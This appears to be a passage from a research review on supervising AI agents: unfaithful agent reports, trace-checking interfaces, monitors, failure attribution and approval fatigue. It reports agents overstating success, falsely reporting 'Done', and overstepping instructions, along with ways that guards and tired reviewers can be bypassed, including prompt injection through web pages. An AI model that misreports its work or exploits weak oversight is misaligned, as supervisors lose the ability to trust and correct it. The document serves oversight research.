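When simple matching rules could not settle whether the log supported a claim, the researchers had an LLM judge it. To test the LLM, they judged 99 of these claims by hand. The LLM accepted 66 and the researchers accepted 36, and they gave the same verdict on 55. Random judgments with the same acceptance rates would agree on about 45, so Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was (55 − 45) / (99 − 45) = 0.185. The researchers report the LLM's overall figure, 35.3% of claims unsupported, but sensibly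 draw no conclusion from it. The LLM accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the researchers rejected, so an interface that relied on it to mark claims as supported would have given false reassurance. The omission result still holds, because an LLM that matches claims to actions too readily would make omission look lower than it is.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) give a better estimate in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They checked by hand 435 reports from the same collection of sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%).

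Yang and colleagues also analysed 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to a different branch from the one the user was waiting for, and reported "Done". The agent had done everything it reported, so a supervisor who only checked that the tests had run would have missed the mistake. Dealing with a false claim took a median of three further messages from the user (mean 4.3) and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time (mean 12.7). The analysis covers only claims that users noticed and challenged, and unchallenged claims may differ.

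Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on building and improving other agents, compared the builders' final reports with records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. The sample is small, but it suggests that a supervisor with little time should check the steps that agents describe as finished.

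### Three studies of people checking traces

To check an agent's claim of success, people have to go back to the trace, where they often miss errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined this in three studies using Magentic-UI, each with twelve people. All participants worked at a large technology company and had some familiarity with agents.

In the first study, where people accepted aquarium prices from an unofficial site and an incomplete list of tuna recipes, each participant ran three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, participants and their agents together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list the recipes and 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium prices.

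The aquarium task shows how users can miss an assumption behind an agent's answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents could get a different price. Only two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching. These results reflect more than the quality of the trace, since some people saw a problem but could not get the agent to fix it.

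In the one failed pizza order, the participant read in the trace that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. A trace can include the agent's own descriptions, which may be wrong, so reading it carefully does not replace checking the page.

Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays for the second study and filled them in by hand. In that study, participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first, looked at finished tasks and judged whether the answers were right.

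| Design | What it shows | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements overall | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 57% | 391 s |
| Citation | A written justification with links to screenshots | 52% | 63% | 390 s |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions | 65% | 77% | 525 s |

The specification did best but took the longest. Each design had its own three tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. The percentages for wrong answers come from only about two dozen judgements per design.

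### Why a reasonable process misled people

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

A sensible process is weak evidence that an answer is right, because an agent may follow the same process when it gets the answer wrong. In the supplier run, a flowchart might show the agent opening a supplier's website, finding the price and saving it. The flowchart would look the same if the agent had mistakenly saved a price that included tax. A flowchart can reveal a bad plan, such as one with no step for delivery records, but not an error within a step. One participant caught an error because the process had skipped a criterion in the question.

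Other people took a claim as confirmed just because it came with supporting evidence. Some didn't open all the screenshots for a claim, and some believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed information. The specification helped with a different problem, since it could show that the agent had failed to find something. One participant said the other two designs conveyed confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any".

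Removing the process from the display altogether would be a mistake, though. Participants using the specification went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations, and some complained that the checklist had lost its context. On average, participants ranked Magentic-UI's original display last by preference, but the eight who were asked about checking answers ranked it first for that purpose because of its detail.

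### Faster checks and more confidence

The third study tested an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had left it unknown, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Selecting a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of Magentic-UI's display. Half the answers were wrong.

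| Measure | Magentic-UI display | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

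Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual results vary. When people found an error, they took an average of 41 seconds less with the new interface, and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives 0.67, and a correction for small samples reduces this to 0.65. The minus sign in the table means the new interface took less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

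The study is small, so its confidence intervals matter as much as its effects. The interval for finding errors faster includes zero, so the data are compatible with no improvement. The interval for confidence in missed errors only just excludes zero, and it was calculated as if several judgements by the same person came from different people, which can make it too narrow.

The small gain in accuracy came from the right answers, of which participants wrongly rejected two with the old interface and none with the new one. Participants also judged 24 wrong answers with each interface, and the published averages imply that they caught 13 and missed 11 both times. They felt surer about the errors they missed when they used the new interface.

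The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers filled in the checklist from the trace, ticking each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even when the claim was false. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

A designer could show the tick only for requirements that an action in the log has verified. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly suggest marking any outcome claimed in a self-report, such as a passed test, that no action in the log verifies. This would catch the tests that never ran, but would miss a test that ran and checked the wrong thing.

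Ordinary use might produce worse results than this study. Participants could search the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

### Why VibeTrace gave better results

Yan and colleagues got much more encouraging results with VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's actions as a chain of connected nodes and marks failed actions in red. They showed 20 people with experience of coding agents excerpts from ten real sessions and asked one multiple-choice question about each. Each person saw five excerpts in VibeTrace and five as plain terminal output from OpenCode, the agent program that VibeTrace runs on. Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace, taking an average of 44.0 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 99.7 seconds with the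 terminal output. Both differences were statistically significant.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast between these results and those of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues. Yan and colleagues asked what an agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. The trace contains those answers, and a better drawing makes them easier to find. For example, a red node can show the reader which command failed. Magentic-UI's users had to decide whether an answer was true, which can depend on a page the agent never opened or an assumption it never stated. A reseller's price would not produce a red node, because every action that led to it succeeded.

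Multiple-choice questions also make errors easier to find. Readers who are asked where an error is know that there is one, and the options narrow their search. A supervisor looking at a finished run has no such help. VibeTrace also had more room to improve on its comparison display, because OpenCode's terminal output is plain text, whereas Magentic-UI already had summaries, screenshots and links between them.

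VibeTrace's result is therefore good evidence that a diagram helps people diagnose a failure they already know about. AgentGUI's chart, which helped people answer questions about durations, had a similar advantage. Even then, a person has to judge which failures matter. One VibeTrace user found three red nodes in a run. The first was a rate limit on a search tool, which didn't affect the later steps. The other two appeared because the agent didn't have permission to write files, which had kept it from producing the web page he wanted.

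HANSEL, the system Zhang and colleagues built after labelling the web agents' steps, shows the pages an answer depends on. The agent's searches and filters are still in place, and people can click through the pages. In a study of HANSEL, fourteen participants also had to judge whether answers were right. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and could correct them. When participants reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with an ordinary chat display with links to sources. They got 46 of 56 answers right with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it. As in the third Magentic-UI study, the new display saved time but made much less difference to accuracy.

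One of the wrong answers in that study came from an agent asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It had applied the student filter and sorted the results by price, so a summary of its process would have looked fine. But the search box on the page showed that it had searched in "Highland Park" instead of Detroit.

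## Automated checks that point the supervisor to problems

A person could have caught the Highland Park error in seconds by looking at the search box, but would first have had to find that page among everything the agent had opened. A developer can have a program or a second model go through the record of the run and return a short list of places to check.

Checkers do three different jobs, and being good at one says little about the others.

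| Job | Example from the supplier run | What the checker needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results against stated conditions | Does every supplier have a price without tax? | Conditions that someone wrote down | A requirement that nobody stated |
| Find the step that caused a failure | Which action put the reseller's price into the table? | A run known to have failed | A failure with no single cause |
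| Surface choices the agent did not mention | Did the agent assume an order of 100 units? | A sense of what matters to the client | A choice that left no mark in the record |

All three examine work that has already happened, unlike Magentic-UI's action guards, which judge an action before it runs.

Some checks hardly need a model. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* describes a rule-based filter that monitors a group of agents for error messages, repeated actions and very long tool outputs, and calls a model only when it finds one. On GAIA, a benchmark of general problem-solving tasks, this cut one agent framework's token use by 30% and left its success rate at 50.9%. In the supplier run, the filter might flag price agent 2 for paging through the same website repeatedly, but it would not flag the reseller's price, because collecting that price caused no error. The model it calls can also replace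 a long tool output with a cleaned-up version, so an interface should keep the original for a supervisor who wants to see what the website showed.

### AgentGUI's automated manager

OrchVis's goal verifier tests results against conditions that the user can edit before the run. AgentGUI has an automated manager, an LLM that writes the conditions itself. It starts when the user asks for an audit, or at a set interval if an agent is idle and its task is not yet marked as solved. It then works in four steps:

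1. It splits the agent's task into criteria that it can verify.
2. It gathers evidence from the agent's transcript and files.
3. It judges each criterion against the evidence.
4. It leaves an audit report. It then either marks the session as solved or prompts the agent to read the report and resume.

For step B of the supplier run, the manager might write much the same criteria as the consultant did for OrchVis, including that each price must come from the supplier's own website. If it found a reseller's address beside supplier 9, it would send price agent 2 back to work without involving the consultant. But the criteria come from the task description, so if the consultant forgot to mention tax, the manager would have little reason to check for it. Showing the consultant the criteria first would probably help, since reading a few lines takes less time than reading an audit.

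Zhao and colleagues tested the manager on agents that had to read a synthetic patient chart of 98 files and produce 15 deliverables. They ran worker models of four sizes 50 times each. After one audit, the completion rate rose from 10% to 26% for the smallest model, from 54% to 70% and from 44% to 78% for the two mid-sized models, and from 92% to 98% for the largest. The manager used no more than 1% of the tokens.

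These are large gains for so little computation, but the task suited the manager. The scorer only checked whether the deliverables existed, so an agent that put the wrong blood pressure in the right file would have passed. The model that improved most had tended to save files to paths that its sandbox (the closed environment it ran in) rejected, and the manager flagged the missing files. A plain instruction to check the folder might have worked as well, but the experiment didn't test that. The manager audited only incomplete runs, so the results don't show how often it would send back finished work.

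### Choices the agent did not mention

Suppose price agent 2 leaves out suppliers that list prices only in dollars and doesn't report it. The remaining prices might meet every criterion, and the choice might be sensible, but the consultant would want to know about it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench to test whether models can find such choices in software projects. They count a choice as consequential if it affects the task's goals, its constraints or how someone should interpret the result. The most serious choices break an explicit constraint, change what the task means, risk substantial rework or would probably change the user's mind. Less serious ones are easier to reverse but still affect things like cost or quality.

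AgentMonBench has three sets of 100 cases:

- **SpecGAP** starts from a software project and a detailed document describing it. The researchers deleted 484 requirements from the documents and left the code alone. The monitor (their word for the checking model) has to find behaviour that the code implements and the document no longer mentions, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions.
- **SilentSwap** keeps the document and changes the code. Each project contains five changes that contradict the document but pass all its existing tests. One example replaces exact matching of answers with a looser comparison of meaning. For each change, the researchers wrote a new test that passed on the original code and failed on the altered code.
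- **FeedbackTrace** uses real coding sessions from SWE-chat, the collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also studied. In each session, the user objected to something the agent had decided. The researchers cut the record just before the objection and asked the monitor which decision the user most needed to confirm, with one or two pieces of evidence.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models, first with ordinary access to the code or record and then with their own method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG), a program that groups related evidence before the monitor reads it. In a session record, for example, EBG groups each user request with the actions and replies that followed.

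| Set | What the score measures | Ordinary access | With EBG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Missing requirements identified (F1) | 0.12 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.56 |
| SilentSwap | Overlap with the changed lines of code | 0.26 to 0.56 | 0.41 to 0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace | Agreement with the reference decision | 0.26 to 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.52 |
| FeedbackTrace | Sessions with at least one correct piece of evidence | 34% to 55% | 37% to 61% |

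The ranges run from the weakest model to the strongest. EBG helped a good deal with locating changed code but much less with recognising the decision a user would question. All eight models ran with reasoning off or set to low, so these scores may understate what they can do.

FeedbackTrace is closest to the consultant's situation, although its sessions come from coding, not from a hierarchy of agents doing research. It includes only decisions that users noticed and objected to, so it leaves out the choices nobody noticed, which are the ones a supervisor most needs help with.

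Averaged over three monitors with ordinary access, the share of sessions with correct evidence fell from 67% for the shortest third of records to 42% for the longest third. The median record in the longest third had about 86,000 tokens, and a hierarchy working for several hours could easily produce more.

Sun and colleagues also examined why those three monitors failed when they used EBG. In SpecGAP and SilentSwap, the monitors chose which files to read, and in 69% to 81% of failures they had read the relevant code. In FeedbackTrace, the relevant events were in view in every failure. Better search would therefore fix only a minority of the misses, because the monitors usually had the evidence but failed to recognize why it mattered.

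### Naming the agent and naming the step

When the consultant already knows that the report is wrong, they need to find where the error came from, which researchers call failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the run to fail. A checker can get credit for naming that exact step or the agent that took it.

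Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step, because an agent may take many steps. If web agent 2 copied a wrong price in step 30 of the log, a checker that flagged its harmless search in step 12 would still have named the right agent. The consultant would then know whose work to redo, but not what to change in the instructions.

The Who&When benchmark (2025) made this a standard test. It contains 184 failed runs which, according to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), came from two multi-agent systems running on GPT-4o. The benchmark's original results for the exact step were 25.5% on one part of the data and 8.8% on the other.

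*DeFA* (2026) reports more recent results on the same runs. Three models, using a simple method that examines the trace step by step, named the right agent in 41% to 47% of runs and the exact step in 22% to 27%. They named a step within three steps of the error in 59% to 61%. Specialised methods can do better, though researchers disagree about how much of the reported improvement is real.

The looser score may matter more to a supervisor. By reading the guessed step and the three on either side, the consultant could find the error in about six failures out of ten. *StepFinder* (2026) similarly ranks suspicious steps and measures how often the true error appears near the top of the list. Unlike a single guess, a ranked list gives a person other steps to check if the first is wrong.

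Hierarchies make automated checks harder. *CoLFA* (2026) identifies two obstacles, interleaved steps and cluttered content. In the supplier run, web agents 2 and 3 work at the same time, so a chronological log mixes prices with delivery records. CoLFA uses the handoffs between agents to group related steps before a model reads them.

Mistakes are hard to locate even in a single agent's work on a long task. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), Rahman, Kim and colleagues marked the first mistake by hand in software and computer-use runs of up to 200 steps. They report that the best of six models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, found it in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. A small model that they trained on such labels did better than the much larger ones, so part of the difficulty may be a lack of training on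 this task.

### Does every failure have a faulty step?

A low score can also mean that the question has no good answer. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of failed runs, because the failure built up gradually. If step A misses three suppliers, the agent may have taken no wrong action and only stopped searching too soon, so any step that a checker names will be somewhat arbitrary.

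Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, show how this can distort scores. They studied customer-service agents whose success depends on the final state of a database. They replayed each failed run to look for the earliest change that put the correct result out of reach, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent had given up, and the convention was to label the point where it gave up. A rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data, so a checker could score 80% on such a benchmark without having learned anything about agents' mistakes.

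A different weakness of benchmarks with artificial errors is that the errors can be recognisable from their wording. Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting an error into a successful run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested a simple word-counting classifier that looked at each step separately. On runs from the two text-based systems that record the agent's reasoning, it picked the faulty step 95% to 100% of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 read whole runs from one of these systems and scored 56% to 59%.

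Xu and Gao then compared inserted errors with natural ones on another benchmark, AFTraj. A word-counting classifier found 66% of the inserted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. The consultant's agents will make natural errors, so a checker that ranks first because it finds inserted errors could be the worse choice.

Even on the easier task of naming the faulty agents, scores depend on how answers are graded. Xu and Gao's third benchmark, Aegis, tests whether a model can identify which agents in a conversation were at fault. On a measure that gives partial credit, always blaming every agent scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%. When only the exact set of faulty agents counted as correct, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. A supervisor deciding which agents' work to keep needs something like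 the exact set.

### How false alarms add up

Even a fairly accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 10 of a run's 1,000 steps are faulty, and the checker flags 80% of faulty steps (its sensitivity) and 5% of sound ones (its false positive rate). On average, it will flag 8 faulty steps and about 50 sound ones, so about 86% of its flags will be false alarms.

| | Faulty steps | Sound steps | Total |
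|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 49.5 | 57.5 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 940.5 | 942.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of about 58 alarms are real, or roughly one in seven. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%.

The checker is still useful. The consultant reads 58 steps instead of 1,000 and finds eight errors, while 58 random steps would contain fewer than one on average. An unflagged step has a 0.2% chance of being faulty, compared with 1% for all steps. But if each alarm interrupts the consultant, they may well begin to dismiss alarms after six false ones in a row. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to rank runs for human review, which lets a supervisor start with the most suspicious runs and stop when time runs out.

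Real errors are less evenly spread than those in this example. Rahman and colleagues found that a software agent's next step was wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. Ten faulty steps might therefore form two or three clusters, and one true alarm in each could lead the consultant to the rest. False alarms may cluster too, if the checker repeatedly flags one agent's harmless habit. In both cases, an interface that groups neighbouring alarms would reduce how much the consultant has to read.

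Measured false positive rates for unmentioned choices are much higher than 5%. Sun and colleagues gave three monitors 50 sessions that contained a decision the user should hear about and 50 that did not. With EBG, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the sessions with such a decision and 16% of those without, so 27 of its 35 alarms were correct. If only 5% of sessions contained such a decision, the same rates would produce 27 true alarms and 152 false ones per 1,000 sessions, so only 15% of alarms would be correct. GPT-5.6 Luna came close to flagging everything, with 94% of the sessions that contained such a decision and 84% of those that did not.

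### When the checker resembles the agent

The 80% sensitivity figure also assumes that the checker catches this agent's errors as often as it caught the errors in its test. Suppose price agent 2 reads an ambiguous web page and mistakes a price that includes tax for one that doesn't. A checker that runs on the same model may misread the page in the same way. If the agent gets 10 prices wrong, a checker that misses 20% of errors at random would let about two through, but one that shares the agent's misreadings might let through seven or eight. The supervisor couldn't tell this from the checker's good score on other agents' mistakes.

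In AgentGUI's experiment, the manager and all the workers were Qwen3.5 models of different sizes. The experiment can't show how much this similarity matters, because noticing a missing file takes little interpretation.

One precaution is to use a checking model from another company. Sun and colleagues scored their monitors' answers with two judges from different model families, so that the results would depend less on either one. Using a different model helps less when both models rely on the same misleading source. In the failed pizza order, for example, a checker that read only the trace would probably have agreed with the agent about what was in the cart, even if it used another company's model.

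Giving a reviewer different evidence may matter as much as using a different model. Sun and colleagues added a review procedure to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that makes it inspect particular records before it reports a result. In one task, adding training data to a classifier raised its score from 86 to 90 correct answers out of 120. Codex recommended the new version when it ran without the procedure, but with it, Codex traced the added data, found that 8 of the 80 samples were altered copies of test records, and kept the old version. Codex was reviewing its own work, yet it found the error once it checked the relevant records. The researchers ran each of five such tasks once with the procedure and once without, which is too few runs to show how often this would work.

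An unreliable checker can be useful if its findings are easy to verify. If an alarm reads "supplier 9's price comes from a reseller" and links to the saved page, the consultant can confirm or dismiss it in a few seconds. This makes false alarms less of a problem, provided that the link leads to the right page and the consultant opens it. Even with EBG, the best monitors in FeedbackTrace cited a correct piece of evidence in only 61% of sessions, and some of Magentic-UI's users left screenshots unopened.

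Citations don't help with errors that the checker misses, because without an alarm the supervisor has no citation to open. A partial remedy is to report evidence for the criteria that passed as well as those that failed. If the audit reports that all twelve prices exclude tax and links to twelve pages, the consultant can open two or three of them at random. These spot checks could catch a misreading that the checker shares with the agent.

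Re-running the work can provide stronger evidence than a citation for a claim about which step caused a failure. *Dittany* (2026) describes an earlier system, DoVer, that tests such claims by changing the suspected step and running the task again. If a checker attributes the wrong ranking to the reseller's price, the consultant could correct that price, repeat steps D and E, and see whether a different supplier comes first. The consultant would need to stop before step F, which would send the client a second email.

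## When to call the supervisor, and how many agents one person can oversee

The consultant can stop a run before step F only if something draws their attention to it in time. They may be in a meeting or looking at another run, so the designer has to decide what is worth an interruption and whether the agent should wait for a reply. Interfaces have four main ways to ask for attention:

| Method | Example from the supplier run | Does the agent wait? | Main weakness |
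|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | The email agent proposes to send the report. | Yes | The supervisor may approve without reading. |
| Question | Price agent 2 asks whether to convert dollar prices. | Usually | The agent may not realise that it should ask. |
| Alert | A monitor reports that price agent 2 has loaded one page twenty times. | No | The harm may come before anyone looks. |
| Review queue | Twelve prices wait for a check, each with a saved page. | No | Later steps may use the prices before anyone checks them. |

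A queue suits step B, because the consultant can still correct a price afterwards. Step F needs a gate. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends setting an explicit rule for each kind of consequential action, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, while low-risk browsing may need only a log and a later check. It also recommends that agents prefer reversible actions where they can. For example, the email agent could save a draft for the consultant to send. The run could then finish without waiting for anyone, and no agent would need permission to send email.

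### Magentic-UI's action guard

Magentic-UI decides which actions need approval in two stages. First, the developer gives every type of action one of three labels:

- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file. The supervisor has to approve each one.
- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling. The agent goes ahead.
- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button. An LLM judge looks at the proposed action and decides whether to ask the supervisor.

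The middle label is needed because a click can enlarge a photo or place an order. The guard is also most likely to fail on actions with this label. If the email agent uses a webmail page, pressing "Send" is an ordinary click, so whether the consultant gets to approve the email depends on the judge. The same is true of the "Submit" button on a supplier's quote form. A developer could remove the uncertainty for step F by giving the email agent a separate function for sending and labelling it always irreversible.

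People disagree about how often a guard should ask for approval. Six of the twelve participants in the user study by Mozannar and colleagues thought that adding an item to a shopping cart shouldn't need approval, while two preferred more requests than strictly necessary. Those who mentioned payments, emails and subscriptions wanted to approve them. Four participants asked for an option besides yes and no. The consultant might well want one too, to reply "send it, but take out supplier 9 first".

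Approvals can also miss harm because, as the Tech Policy Press commentary *When AI Agents Fail People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* points out, users authorise single operations, while harm depends on the outcome. For example, the consultant could approve an email with the right recipient and attachment, and the attachment could still contain a reseller's price. A better gate for step F would list any unresolved warnings about the report next to the "Approve" button.

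### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve nearly every permission prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, which avoids the prompts altogether.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, only 0.3% of actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Claude Code doesn't ask before reading a file, so the actions it does ask about aren't a random sample, but a careful reviewer would probably still approve most of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, perhaps because a plan gives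 them more to disagree with.

Stronger evidence of fatigue comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, a model that screens actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

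The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. It follows that both caught the same 137 and missed the same 110. If the testers had reviewed only the 116 commands that the classifier let through, they would have caught 6, so a tired human reviewer adds very little as a second check after the classifier.

Anthropic was using these results to argue for replacing prompts with its classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less at stake than a real supervisor, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The exact rate may differ in other settings, but these limitations are unlikely to fully explain a refusal rate this low.

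*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that approval is a limited resource, and that sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe. It can also make the system easier to attack, because an attacker who gets an agent to make dozens of harmless requests can wear the reviewer down before the harmful one arrives. A guard therefore needs a limit on how often it asks for approval, and something other than a human has to handle the remaining cases.

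### Putting a classifier before the human

In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier takes over most approvals. As Anthropic describes it, a proposed action goes through up to four steps:

1. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without a check.
2. For anything else, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons through the case and makes a final decision.
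4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. Claude Code calls the human only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two checks together blocked 0.4%. In a run with 1,000 harmless calls, the two checks would therefore wrongly block about 4 instead of 85, and the agent could usually work around those without human help. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent.

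Consent is harder to establish in a hierarchy because a sub-agent receives the orchestrator's instruction where a user's message would normally be. Suppose the consultant asks only for a comparison, and the orchestrator tells price agent 2 to request quotes from suppliers 7 to 12. A classifier that reads only price agent 2's conversation would find a clear instruction to request the quotes, although no human gave it.

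Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when one agent delegates work to another, while the consultant's original request is still available for comparison. It runs the classifier again when the results come back, in case instructions planted in a web page changed what the sub-agent was doing. This second check covers all the sub-agent's actions, but the classifier can only attach a warning for the orchestrator, and that helps little if the sub-agent has already submitted the forms.

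### Treating the user as the agent to ask last

Collecting a reseller's price is not a dangerous action, so no guard would stop it. The consultant will hear about such a problem during the run only if an agent asks or a monitor detects it. Developers can change Magentic-UI's instruction to try the other agents before asking the supervisor. Mozannar and colleagues arrived at that instruction by trying out the system, because they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile.

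The rule keeps interruptions rare, but it has an agent ask when it is stuck, which is the wrong signal. Price agent 2 is not stuck once it has found a reseller's price, so it does not ask. Task duration might be a useful extra signal. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Magentic-UI took a median of 114 seconds on tasks it got right and 237 seconds on those it got wrong. Most tasks succeeded, though, so an alert based on time alone would also flag many slow runs that were going well.

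Mozannar and colleagues tested how much it helps agents to ask a user for help, using 162 tasks from the GAIA benchmark. GPT-4o ran the agents, and an LLM without tools played the user. The simulated user commented on the plan, helped when the agents asked, and gave the final answer if they failed to produce one. This user was either o4-mini, a stronger model, or GPT-4o with a human-written plan for solving the task, to imitate a person who knows the subject.

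| Setup | Tasks solved | Tasks in which the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 30.3% | |
| With a stronger model as user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With an informed user | 51.9% | 10% |

The few questions put to the informed simulated user may not explain the whole rise in success from 30.3% to 51.9%, a gain of about 35 of the 162 tasks. That user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, or about 29. Mozannar and colleagues don't report how many of those answers were right, but if most were, much of the gain came from the simulated user's own answers. The human-written plans often contained the answer, too. Instructions not to reveal it failed in 6% of the tasks in which Magentic-UI gave the final answer.

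Mozannar and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, since a real user can step in without being asked. That claim seems too strong, because a simulated user reads every plan, replies at once and never has another run to supervise. The experiment does show that agents do better when someone with relevant knowledge is available, but it is unknown how much of the improvement came from well-timed questions. Newer models may also need less help with the same tasks.

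### When a scheduled check saves time

The interface can also ask the supervisor to check at chosen points, whether or not the agent thinks it needs help. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model for choosing those points. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. When a result looked wrong, participants usually examined each step from the beginning until they found the first error, then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the work.

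The model adds up the time for each of these activities. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to finish the task correctly is then:

T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [D(m) + K(m) + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

- C is the time to confirm that the work looks right at step j.
- P is the probability that every step from i + 1 to j is right.
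- V(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end, if the system chooses the later checks well.
- Q(m) is the probability that the first error is in step m. The sum covers every step from i + 1 to j.
- D(m) is the time to inspect the steps from i + 1 to m and find the error.
- K(m) is the time to explain the correction.
- R(m, j) is the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j.

A program works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest total. The total excludes the time the agent takes to do each step once, because that time is the same under every schedule.

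For example, suppose price agent 2 takes ten similar steps. Confirming takes 30 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing a step takes 20. The table shows the extra time in seconds if the run contains at most one error. It leaves out the time to explain the correction, which is also the same either way.

| | Check after step 10 | Check after steps 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 30 | 60 |
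| Error in step 2 | 250 | 180 |
| Error in step 9 | 145 | 150 |

If the error is in step 2, a check after step 5 saves the agent from redoing steps 6 to 10. If the error is in step 9, the check only shortens the search for it, and the extra confirmation takes slightly more time than that saves. The check saves about 17 seconds on average when each step has a 90% chance of being right, but adds about 24 seconds at 99%, because most runs then contain no error to find.

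Zhou and colleagues then tested the model with 48 people from a university community, using simulated agents for shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's schedule and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a reduction of 13.5%. The schedule reduced task time by about 29% when errors came early and about 2% when they came in the middle, but it made tasks 4.5% slower when errors came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks.

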